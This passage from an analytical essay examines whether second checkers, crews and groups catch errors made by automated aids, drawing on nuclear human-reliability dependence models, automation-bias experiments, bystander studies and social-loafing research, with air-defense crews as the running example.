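At high dependence, the second checker catches fewer than half of the errors the first one missed, and at complete dependence it catches none.

The equations look arbitrary, but Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one expression:

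second checker's miss rate = a + (1 − a) × k

Here a, the degree of dependence, is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. It can be read as the probability that the second checker is bound to repeat the first one's miss; otherwise, the second checker makes a fresh attempt. The shared-fault formula has the same form. In the example with c = 0.05 and p = 0.2, the picture hides one error in twenty. One watcher misses 24% of the errors and both miss 8.8%, so the second watcher misses about 37% of those that the first one missed. This makes a about 17%, slightly above THERP's moderate level.

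Dependence matters more when the checkers are good. If each misses one error in a thousand, then by the product rule both will miss one in a million. At low dependence, both will miss about 51 in a million. The second checker, however skilled, will then miss at least one in twenty of the errors the first one missed, so training the second checker further soon makes little difference.

### What a second, third and fourth checker are worth

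Many analysts use a simpler method called SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), which borrows THERP's five levels of dependence. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) quotes and explains the method's rule for a series of checkers. The original error counts as the first event and the first checker's miss as the second. The analyst must assume at least moderate dependence for the third event, a second checker's miss, and at least high dependence for the fourth, a third checker's miss.

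Suppose three checkers, each working alone, would miss one error in ten. Assume zero dependence for the first and the minimum level for the other two. The probability that all three miss an error is then 0.1 × 0.229 × 0.55, or about 0.013, compared with 0.001 if they were treated as independent. The third checker reduces the misses by a little less than half, while the first reduces them by nine-tenths.

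Whaley and Kelly think analysts apply this rule too widely. They limit it to a checker who stands over the operator's shoulder to catch an error, and whose relationship with the operator makes it plausible that the checker will repeat the mistake. Their example is two people who know and trust each other well and do the check without a form. Analysts can also assume less dependence if they record a compelling reason. The rule is a caution against counting every extra checker as fully independent, and it doesn't measure what any of them catches. Some pairs in a combat information center do resemble the example, such as a supervisor watching the screen of an operator they know well.

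For larger errors, such as failing to diagnose an accident, Whaley and Kelly attribute dependence to mindset. People who have misunderstood a situation interpret new facts to fit the misunderstanding, so their next action is likely to be wrong too. If the first error was only a slip by someone who understands the situation, a second error is no more likely than usual. By that reasoning, an operator who reads altitude from the wrong line should be easier to correct than one who is sure an attack has begun, though both might say the aircraft is descending.

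In their account, the remedy is new information that changes people's understanding of the situation. It can come from any source, such as an alarm, a reading, a remark from a colleague or a sign that the current approach isn't working. If people explain it away, the dependence remains.

Whaley and Kelly warn that neither new people nor a long interval guarantees independence, because an organization's culture can give separate crews the same mistaken belief. On a warship, for example, a relief watch might have heard the same intelligence briefing as the earlier watch and expect the same attack. Its members would be rested and uninvolved in the earlier mistake, but they could still interpret the same ambiguous track as the earlier watch did.

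Whaley and Kelly use an incident at a nuclear plant to show how new information can make a later failure independent of an earlier one. While the reactor was shut down, a relief valve stuck open. The operators isolated the leak within 17 minutes, after about 2,000 gallons of cooling water had drained away. Analysts considered what would have happened if the operators had not recognized the loss. As the water kept falling, the pumps would have begun to malfunction and set off alarms, and the operators would have had 70 minutes to add water. Whaley and Kelly judged that the alarms would force the operators to think again, so they assigned zero dependence between failing to diagnose the leak and failing to add water.

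That judgment may be reasonable when alarms are loud and operators have an hour to respond. But it is still a judgment, and Whaley and Kelly themselves list disbelief of indications among the causes of dependence. An air-defense crew with an error in its air picture that it cannot check is in a worse position, because it has no such alarm.

In 2021, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a newer model of dependence, in which an analyst works out how one failed action changes the circumstances of later ones. For a crew, that would mean asking what the first watcher's mistake changes for the second. The mistake may put a wrong label on the screen, for example, or use up the time for another check.

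### Where the numbers come from

According to Yang and Park, THERP's values of 5%, 14.3% and 50% never had a documented technical basis, and the handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used these values, which are not measurements, unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park have begun to estimate the values from experiments. They count the trials in which a first action failed (w) and the trials in which both that action and a later one failed (m). The fraction m/w is then the observed failure rate of the later action after the first has failed. Setting it equal to a + (1 − a)k and solving for a gives

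a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

The estimate is zero if the later action fails no more often than its ordinary rate k, and 100% if it fails every time the first one does.

The data came from students who raised a reactor's power from 2% to 50% on a simplified nuclear plant simulator. Professionals made too few errors on it for their data to be useful. The estimated dependence ranged from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. All eight estimates are above THERP's moderate level, and Yang and Park conclude that no single level can represent that range.

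The individual estimates rest on very few failures. In one pair, two of 15 students failed the first action and one of those two also failed the second, so the estimate is about 50%. If just one of those two students had a different result on the second action, the estimate would have been zero or 100%. In each of the eight example pairs, at least one student failed both actions, so the examples include no pair with an estimate of zero. The range is therefore a poor guide to how much dependence is typical.

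The choice of k, the error rate without dependence, probably also pushes the estimates up. Yang and Park couldn't measure this rate, so they used the standard SPAR-H value of 0.001. But the students failed the first action of a pair in roughly 6% to 33% of trials. If they ordinarily failed the later action closer to 10% of the time, the lowest estimate would fall from 20% to about 11%.

Yang and Park also examined whether six conditions went with higher dependence. Estimated dependence was about 26 percentage points lower between actions in different windows of the interface than between actions in the same window, which would fit the idea that a shared interface links errors. But it was about 28 points higher when the two actions required different kinds of thinking, perhaps because a diagnosis and the action that follows from it are really one task. The six conditions accounted for only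 about 37% of the variation, and Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary.

The data concern successive actions by one operator, not two watchers. A student operator who misunderstands the plant carries that misunderstanding into the next step, whereas a second watcher may start with a different idea of what is happening. Dependence between two watchers could therefore be lower than between one student's steps. It could also be higher if both watchers accept the same wrong label, since the student gets new readings between steps. The formula would also work for two watchers if somebody counted the errors that both missed.

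## Whether crews make fewer automation errors than individuals

Researchers have seldom given individuals and pairs the same faulty aid and counted their errors, which is the direct way to find out what a second watcher adds. Most experiments on automation bias test one person at one screen. The main exception is *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), in which pairs of students did no better than students working alone. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation* (1998), gives the details and also describes an earlier experiment on how one person behaves with the same aid.

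### One student and a faulty aid

In the earlier experiment, 80 students each flew a simple NASA flight simulator alone. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

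The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, so each student had six chances to make an omission error. On six other occasions it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, so each student also had six chances to make a commission error. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

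Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't have it. They also underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. People can evidently distrust an aid in general and still fail to check what is on the screen at the moment. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the events made more errors of both kinds, though this correlation doesn't show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

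### Adding a co-pilot

For the next experiment, Skitka recruited 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 formed 48 pairs. They used the same simulator for four flights instead of eight.

In each pair of students, the pilot controlled the joystick and pressed all the buttons, as a solo student did. The co-pilot watched for the same events and also had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for navigation and radio work. Both students learned every task, and the experimenters told both they were responsible for monitoring.

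There were again six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. A second watcher could in principle have caught all twelve errors, because the correct information was on the screen and the students knew which source to believe.

The 96 crews, some of them a single student, made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either, so any gap between pairs and solo students could plausibly be due to chance. Skitka gives no separate averages for pairs and solo students, so it isn't clear which did slightly better.

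### Could the experiment have missed a benefit?

A result like this may mean that the second person added nothing, or that the experiment was too small to detect the benefit. To tell which, we need to know how large a benefit to expect.

If the overall averages are taken as the rates for someone working alone, that person misses 1.85 of the 6 unannounced events (31%) and follows 3.25 of the 6 wrong instructions (54%). Two independent checkers would both miss an event about 10% of the time (0.31²) and both follow a wrong instruction about 29% of the time (0.54²). With six opportunities for each kind of error, that is about 0.6 omission errors and 1.8 commission errors.

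Whether 48 crews of each size are enough to reveal such a gap depends on how much the crews differ among themselves. Their standard deviation, a measure of that spread, was 1.81 for omission errors and 1.88 for commission errors. The typical chance fluctuation in the difference between two groups of 48 crews (its standard error) is therefore

1.81 × √(2/48) = 0.37

for omission errors, and 0.38 for commission errors. The table shows what follows from this, using the usual 5% threshold for significance.

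| | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all crews | 1.85 | 3.25 |
| Expected for independent pairs | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Gap between them | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of detecting that gap | 93% | 97% |
| Chance of detecting a gap of half an error | about 25% | about 25% |

The experiment would very probably have shown a difference if the second student had been an independent check. This calculation is slightly off because the overall average includes the pairs. If the pairs did better than average, the solo students must have done worse. Allowing for this changes the two gaps to about 1.5 and 1.4, which doesn't change the conclusion.

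But the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit, so the data don't establish that crews are no better than individuals. A reduction of half an omission error, for example, is more than a quarter of the average and would be a worthwhile safety gain from adding one person.

We can also put a rough limit on how well these particular pairs did. A gap of about 0.75 errors would have been significant, so the actual gap must have been smaller than that, or at most about half of what independent pairs would have achieved. In terms of the nuclear engineers' degree of dependence, a, and a single checker's miss rate, k, the second checker removes

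k − k × (a + (1 − a)k) = (1 − a) × k(1 − k)

An independent second checker would remove k(1 − k), and dependence leaves only a fraction 1 − a of that benefit. If the pairs got at most half of the benefit, a was at least about one half, which is THERP's "high" level. That limit applies to this sample, and another 96 crews might well give a different one.

Some of this dependence may have come from gauge movements that were hard for anyone to notice, rather than from working together. If so, even the most conscientious pair would have made more than 0.6 omission errors.

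### What the co-pilots may have been doing

The error counts don't show why the co-pilots added so little. Some may have been working on a multiplication problem when a gauge moved. Others may have been watching the screen but, like the pilot, waiting for the aid to announce the change. Still others may have looked at the gauge without registering that it had moved.

Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a problem still had to persuade the pilot to act. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds in the red zone, and the co-pilot had to spot it, speak up and persuade the pilot within that time. The co-pilot probably had even less time to object to a wrong instruction, because the objection had to come before the pilot responded. Both students may also have made less effort because someone else was also watching the display (social loafing).

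The arithmetic made the pairs more like a real crew, since nearly everybody in a combat information center has another job, but it also means the experiment didn't compare one attentive watcher with two. A pair with nothing to do except watch might have done much better, and Skitka's results can't rule that out.

The co-pilots met only two of the four conditions that helped the Navy navigation teams catch errors. They had access to the pilot's work and knew enough to judge it, but their attention was divided, and they shared the pilot's perspective because both used the same screen and aid. A navigation error could show up in the plotter's lines on the chart, but the co-pilots could do their multiplication correctly even when every gauge was in the red.

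### Training and reminders

Skitka also tested whether instructions could reduce the errors. A third of the crews received the usual training, which told them that they could check the aid against the instruments. Another third were told that they must check it. The last third were also told that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of all the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

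Commission errors averaged 3.84 with the usual training, 3.31 when crews had to check and 2.59 when they had learned about the bias. The "Verify" prompt made no difference, and nothing reduced omission errors. In their published article, Skitka and colleagues also report that training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

That difference makes sense because a commission error starts with a message, which gives a trained operator something to be suspicious of. Before an omission error, the aid shows no message, so the operator has to keep scanning the instruments without a reminder. Knowing about the bias may not make it easier to keep scanning for half an hour.

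The evidence for the training is weaker than it looks in the NASA report. Skitka gives the test statistic as F = 12.80, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation, but the F calculated from the three averages and their standard deviations is only about 3.8. (The between-group variance, an intermediate step in calculating F, is about 12.6, so someone may have copied a number from the wrong column.) An F of 3.8 is still significant, but only narrowly. By the same calculation, the bias training was clearly better than the usual training but not clearly better than telling crews that they must check.

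If the effect is real, it is large. The training prevented about 1.25 commission errors per crew, compared with about 1.4 that an independent second person would have prevented. It took a few minutes of explanation and did not require paying another person.

The average of 3.84 also provides a rough check on the result for pairs. Crews with the usual training, half of which were pairs, made almost as many commission errors as the solo students in the earlier experiment, who averaged 3.92 with similar instructions. If the members of each pair had checked independently, the average across these crews should have been about 3.2. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments differed in length.

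### Airline pilots and a fire that wasn't there

Results from students on a simple simulator may not apply to professionals, who have years of practice and more reason to care. Like the student studies, the pilot studies started with people working alone. Aviation Today describes one in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like a Boeing 747-400's. During the flight, the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down.

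Afterward, the same pilots wrote on a questionnaire that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. So they knew the right rule but did not apply it. Some also remembered signs of fire that had never appeared, which the researchers called phantom memory.

*Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier et al., 2001) examined whether this would also happen with professional cockpit crews. Automation bias persisted in crews, and so did the phantom memory of the fire. Neither training about the bias nor prompts to verify had any effect, so the one measure that had helped the students didn't help the professionals.

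The companion simulation with pilots, run at NASA's Ames Research Center, had only two-person crews and no matching group of pilots who flew alone, according to Skitka's NASA report. Skitka ran the student experiment largely to fill that gap. When Mosier and colleagues describe the bias as persisting in crews "compared with solo performers", they are therefore almost certainly comparing the crews with people in the earlier studies, not with individuals tested in the same simulation.

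This matters because pilots may differ in skill. Mosier and colleagues found that performance on a control flight and the importance of the event were the two best predictors of how pilots did on the experimental flights. Without solo pilots drawn from the same pool, we can't say whether the crews made 30% fewer errors than they would have made alone, or just as many. The study shows that a second pilot doesn't remove the bias, which is a weaker finding than the one from students but comes from professional pilots.

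Aviation Today mentions a comparison by other researchers of different equipment rather than different numbers of people. In it, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with only 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists. Perhaps people who have to work through a checklist look at more of the evidence themselves.

Phantom memory is a particular problem for a crew. If one pilot asks whether there are any other signs of fire, the other may sincerely remember an abnormal temperature reading that was never there. The question is a sensible check, but the answer makes the false alarm look better supported. The first pilot would have to look at the gauge to discover the mistake. If both pilots have the same false memory, they will honestly give investigators the same wrong account.

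### Groups that take advice from one AI system

Most newer experiments with AI advisers also test people one at a time, and their error rates vary widely. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the U.S. Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice.

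*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. There is no standard individual error rate to compare crews against, so an experiment has to test individuals and crews on the same task.

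In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups, all recruited online. Participants saw the profile of a criminal defendant and a prediction by COMPAS, a risk-assessment program that American courts have used, and decided whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Members of a group saw the same profile and prediction, and discussed the case in a chat room until they agreed. Each group was meant to have three people, but 43 had only two.

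Groups accepted the program's predictions more often than individuals did, both when the predictions were wrong (68% versus 53%) and when they were right (76% versus 63%). These effects roughly canceled out, so groups were not significantly more accurate than individuals (57.8% versus 55.3%).

One possible reason, based on the chat logs, is that some groups that couldn't agree went with the program's prediction. If each person would accept 53% of the wrong predictions when working alone, and members judge independently, a group of three that votes would accept about 54% of them. A pair that lets the program break ties would accept a wrong prediction unless both members objected, so it would accept 1 − 0.47² = 78% of them. With this experiment's mix of pairs and threes, the average would be about 65%, close to the 68% that Chiang and colleagues found. They didn't establish that the groups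 worked this way, and some groups never discussed the prediction. But the calculation shows that a group can be more prone to automation bias than its members even if nobody is lazy.

If one objection were enough to reject a prediction, the same independent pairs would accept only 28% of the wrong predictions. They would also reject about 60% of the correct ones, compared with 37% for a person alone. So the effect of an extra person on errors depends partly on how the group handles disagreement.

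Even a very careful group in this experiment had limited means of catching a wrong prediction, because the profile listed only eight facts about the defendant, and none of them showed what the defendant later did. In that respect, the wrong predictions were closer to uncheckable picture errors than to the errors of the flight simulator's aid, which a gauge contradicted.

Groups did better in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026), where a wrong answer was easier to expose. Forty-six master's students solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot that was wrong on six of them. Twenty-two students worked alone, and the other 24 worked in groups of four. All the students answered each puzzle privately before seeing the chatbot's answer. The groups then saw its answer either before or after discussing the puzzle.

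The groups showed less automation bias than the individuals. Their final answers were 75% correct when they talked first and 79% correct when they saw the chatbot's answer first, compared with 69% for individuals. Talking first was associated with less automation bias but not with better answers, perhaps because those groups had only one minute left to consider what the chatbot had added.

This is encouraging but very limited evidence. The paper reports six groups, although its averages imply seven, so there were only three or four of each kind. It also measures the bias differently. Natali and colleagues count only cases in which a correct first answer changed to a wrong one after wrong advice, whereas Chiang and colleagues count every acceptance of a wrong prediction, including by people who would have made the same mistake unaided.

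Differences between the tasks may explain the rest of the disagreement. A group member who solves a logic puzzle can often prove the answer to the others, which is impossible with a prediction about a defendant. The student co-pilots could also have proved an answer, by pointing at a gauge, but their pairs showed no clear benefit. They had seconds instead of minutes, and no one had asked them to reach their own answer before the aid gave its instruction.

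In several larger experiments since 2025, AI has a different role, facilitating group discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three chose among job candidates, with each member holding part of the information. The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5% when an AI system encouraged discussion. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and colleagues (2025) tested AI facilitation in an experiment with 281 groups. Members shared more information with AI facilitation, but their final decisions were not significantly better.

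The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* describes an experiment in which teams with an AI member benefited most when the AI had all the relevant information. These studies may help designers improve discussion, but they don't show whether a group catches an adviser's mistakes. A facilitator doesn't give the group a verdict to accept or reject. A fully informed AI member brings in information that the people lack, which an extra operator at a shared display can't do if they see only what everyone else sees.

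### Larger crews and a better experiment

There is very little evidence on larger crews. Nobody seems to have compared three, five or eleven people with one person on a monitoring task with a faulty aid. The closest evidence comes from the online groups of two or three and the handful of student groups of four, and their results point in opposite directions. None of those people had to watch a changing display while doing another job. Any figure for the eleven-person air-defense team on a cruiser is therefore extrapolated from pairs.

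A better experiment would test trained operators on a simulated air picture. They would work alone, in pairs and in crews of four or more, with the same wrong labels and time limits. In some crews the extra members would only watch, and in others they would also do their normal work. Comparing these crews would settle the question that the co-pilots' arithmetic left open.

As a benchmark, researchers could take the results of operators who worked alone, combine them on paper into pairs and larger crews, and count the labels that every member missed. These paper crews account for some labels being hard for everyone, but their members can't distract, mislead or rely on each other. If paper crews miss more labels than the product rule predicts, the cause lies in the display or in habits that the operators share. Working together is causing additional misses if real crews miss more labels than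 paper crews do.

The air picture should also contain a few wrong labels that crews have no way to check. If larger crews reject more of these, they are probably just rejecting more labels in general. Counting their objections to correct labels would confirm this. Eye tracking and recordings of the voice circuits could show whether a watcher who failed to stop an error never looked, looked without noticing, or noticed and kept quiet.

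The main obstacle is sample size. If crews vary as much as Skitka's students did, a study would need about 205 crews of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of half an error in six. No navy is likely to provide that many air-defense teams. But researchers could have each operator work both alone and in a crew, on different scenarios, and compare the same person's errors in the two conditions. This design would need far fewer crews if operators are as consistent from one session to the next as Mosier and colleagues' pilots seem to have been.

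## Whether people check less when someone else is also checking

Social loafing is putting less effort into a task when it is shared. Psychologists distinguish it from diffusion of responsibility, which is feeling less personally obliged to act because others present could act. The co-pilots in Skitka's study may have been loafing, but nobody measured how often they looked at the gauges.

A watcher on a warship is loafing if they seldom look at an aircraft's altitude because three colleagues have it on their screens. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when a watcher sees that the aircraft is climbing but keeps quiet because they assume somebody else will correct the false report. It could silence a crew even if everyone is watching closely.

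### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964, the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese from their apartments and that none had called the police. Commentators blamed moral decay, but Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the reason nobody called, and they staged an emergency to test this.

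Each student in their experiment sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss the problems of college life with students in other rooms. The other voices were all recordings. One speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't ask what the other listeners were doing. Some students believed they were the only listener, and others believed that one or four other people were also listening.

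| Listeners, including the student | Students tested | Reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener reports by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column shows the chance that at least one listener reports, using a formula that Darley and Latané used, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is one listener's chance of reporting and n is the number of listeners. Each listener was less likely to report in a larger group, which almost exactly offset the greater number of listeners. If five listeners had each been as likely to report as a lone listener, the victim would almost certainly have gotten help.

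The larger group was also slower to help. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds, a victim with one listener had about a 50% chance of having received help, while a victim with five listeners had no chance. The chances evened out only later, which would be little help to an air-defense crew with seconds to correct a report.

The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding what to do. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had made no difference to their behavior. So asking crew members whether they rely on each other may not be a good way to find out.

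Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, found no evidence that 38 people watched the murder and did nothing. The experimental effect has stronger support. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled results from more than 7,700 participants and found that people were less likely to help when others were present, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies.

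Groups of real bystanders also help more often than the 1968 figures suggest. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and a victim was more likely to get help when more people were there. Those bystanders could see each other, unlike the students in the separate rooms.

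A crew on headsets is somewhere in between. Its members may not see each other's faces, but they can hear whether anyone has objected yet, which makes it harder to assume that someone else is handling the problem. Most of them also have assigned jobs. An identification operator can hardly assume that identifying the aircraft is a colleague's job, but someone at a neighboring console who happens to notice the altitude could easily assume that a colleague is responsible for it.

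According to EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, Latané and Darley later described how a bystander must notice an event, interpret it as an emergency, and then decide that they are responsible for acting. Diffusion of responsibility mainly interferes with that decision. In the seizure experiment, everyone had already noticed the event because they heard the victim shouting through their headphones. A wrong label on a screen makes no noise, so a watcher has to make some effort to notice it before they can report it.

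### Effort on a shared task

*Social Loafing* (Karau and Williams, 1993) combined 78 studies that compared people working alone with people whose work was pooled. On average, people tried harder when working alone. The difference was moderate, at 0.44 standard deviations, which means that roughly two-thirds of people working alone try harder than the average person in a group.

They explained loafing by proposing that people work hard on a shared task to the extent that they expect their own effort to help produce a result they value. Loafing is therefore greater when nobody can tell who did what, when the task seems unimportant, when a coworker is good at it, and when one person's contribution duplicates another's.

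A shared display meets most of these conditions. Nobody normally knows who has examined a track, colleagues are usually competent, and human redundancy deliberately gives several people the same work. But the importance of the task encourages each operator to check, since a mistake could kill everyone aboard an airliner or the ship. It is hard to tell from the general research which influence would be stronger.

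Effort also tends to fall further as a group grows, according to FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, a chapter in an open textbook, so results from pairs may not apply to a team of eleven.

### The simulated chemical plant

Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin designed a task that records each person's checking directly. It simulates the control room of a chemical plant, with three jobs on one screen. In one job, the operator orders chemicals by subtracting one number from another within ten seconds. In another, the operator opens and closes valves in the right sequence to replace the coolant in two vessels.

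The third job is to supervise an automated system that controls a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the screen shows the system's diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and its proposed action. The raw data are hidden behind buttons. Each diagnosis is based on two measurements, so a full cross-check means opening both. An operator who finds a wrong diagnosis switches the chamber to manual control.

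The chamber disappears after five seconds if the operator does nothing, and each measurement the operator opens adds three seconds. Checking is therefore easy but takes time away from the other two jobs. This resembles a shared display where an operator sees an identity label and can open the sensor data behind it.

Domeinski, Wagner and colleagues (2007), in *Human Redundancy in Automation Monitoring*, found that people who believed a crewmate was supervising the same system checked it less often than people who believed they were working alone. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found the same with 46 participants. People who thought they had a partner also missed more of the failures that the experimenters introduced without warning.

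These experiments showed that a person checks less when someone else is also checking, but they did not show that a pair does worse than one person. The lone operators had checked so thoroughly that a pair could hardly have improved on them. To find out whether two people who each check less still do better than one, researchers had to add up what both members of a pair had checked.

### What the second person added

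Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested this with 36 participants, all but one of them students. Everyone worked for 48 minutes, made 144 diagnoses and used an automated system that never actually failed. Some participants worked alone. The others met a partner, who then sat at the next workstation behind a partition. The experimenters told the partners that only the team's result would count. If one partner caught an error, both would get credit, but the other would receive no alert.

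Operators working alone fully checked an average of 112.3 of the 144 diagnoses (78%). Operators working in pairs each fully checked an average of 84.6 (59%), a quarter fewer. Cymek and colleagues counted a diagnosis as covered if at least one partner had opened both measurements, and by that count the pairs covered 125 (87%).

Two independent people working at the lone operator's rate would leave a diagnosis unchecked only when both skipped it:

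0.22 × 0.22 = 0.048

They would cover about 137 of the 144. The second person could therefore have added nearly 25 checked diagnoses but added about 13, roughly half the possible gain.

It disappeared because each partner did less, not because they checked the same things. Two people who each check 59% of diagnoses at random would cover 119 or 120 between them, slightly fewer than the pairs did. Once the partners' lower effort is taken into account, their misses showed no sign of what the nuclear engineers call dependence. But a calculation that treated the misses as independent would still have been badly wrong if it had used the miss rate of someone tested alone.

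The drop from 78% to 59% is close to the drop Sagan assumed for his hypothetical guards, from 75% effective to 60% when a second guard joined. This lends some support to the first step of his calculation, but it can't show whether a third or fourth person would reduce effort by as much again, which is what Sagan and Bunn disagreed about.

Participants didn't report the difference in effort. Those in pairs knew they weren't solely responsible for the automated system but described themselves as no less motivated than the lone operators did. Darley and Latané's students had also been unaware of any influence.

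### Why half a gain was not significant

The pairs' advantage of 13 diagnoses was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. Cymek and colleagues conclude in their abstract that loafing can "fully compensate" for the gain from a second person. Their averages suggest that loafing offset only part of the gain, but the experiment was too small to tell whether it offset all of it.

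The reported test statistic, F = 1.91, allows a rough calculation of the uncertainty. Its square root, 1.38, is the size of the gap divided by its standard error, so the standard error is

12.7 / 1.38 = 9.2 diagnoses

The difference between pairs and lone operators would have had to reach about 19 diagnoses to be statistically significant. The data are compatible with a pair checking anywhere from six fewer diagnoses than a lone operator to 31 more, a range that includes both no benefit and the full benefit of 25.

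An experiment of this size had only about a 25% chance of detecting a true gain of 13 and about a 75% chance of detecting the full gain. Raising the chance of detecting a gain of 13 to 80% would take about 74 lone operators and 74 pairs.

The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the test's degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis counted each pair twice, once for each member. An even split of the participants would give 18 lone operators and nine pairs.

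The reduction in individual effort was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but its size is also uncertain. By the same method, a partner could have reduced a person's checks by anywhere from 2 to 53.

The trend during the session is more worrying than the average. Lone operators checked slightly more as time went on, perhaps because they became quicker at the other jobs, while members of pairs checked slightly less. Most of the pairs' advantage came in the first eight minutes, and it almost vanished after that except in one four-minute block. A naval watch lasts for hours, and nobody knows whether the decline would continue, level off, or reverse when something unusual appeared on the screen.

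### Telling people that their own work will count

If people loaf because nobody can identify their contribution, they should loaf less when they expect somebody to identify it. Manzey and colleagues' 2013 experiment included a third group who expected the experimenters to track each person's checking and report it back to them. These people checked more than those who had a partner but no such expectation, and having a partner had a smaller effect on them.

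Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested whether people check less when someone else is also checking in two further experiments, this time including failures for participants to find and combining each pair's results. Without individual feedback, members of pairs found 25% fewer failures than lone operators, and pairs together did no better than one person. When people expected individual feedback, they checked and found failures about as well as lone operators, and pairs together did better than one person.

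A second checker can still help even if each person finds 25% fewer failures than they would alone. The table shows what would happen in that case if the two people's misses were otherwise independent.

| Failures a lone operator finds | Each member of a pair finds | The pair finds | The pair would find without loafing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 70% | 84% |
| 78% | 59% | 83% | 95% |
| 89% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
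| 95% | 71% | 92% | 99.8% |

Two people who loaf this much still find more failures than one person who doesn't, unless the lone person would find more than about 89% of them, in which case adding the second person makes the result worse. The danger is therefore greatest where a lone operator is already very careful, as a well-trained operator on a warship might be. In the last row of the table, adding a second person raises the share of failures that nobody finds from 5% to about 8%, when it could have fallen to a fraction of 1%.

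Accountability can also help people who work alone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested 181 participants on the flight simulation that Skitka also used to compare solo students with pairs. People who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation errors. This makes it harder to interpret the Berlin result as a cure for loafing in particular, because individual feedback may make people more careful whether or not they have a partner.

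In the closest of these experiments to air defense, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat-identification task with an aid whose advice was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among participants who were accountable for their results.

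Professionals may be harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

That is only a correlation, and careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Still, it suggests why an instruction that changes a student's behavior might not change a pilot's. Pilots already know that an airline, a regulator and possibly a court will hold them responsible, so hearing it from an experimenter adds little. A naval officer would be in much the same position.

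### Looking without seeing

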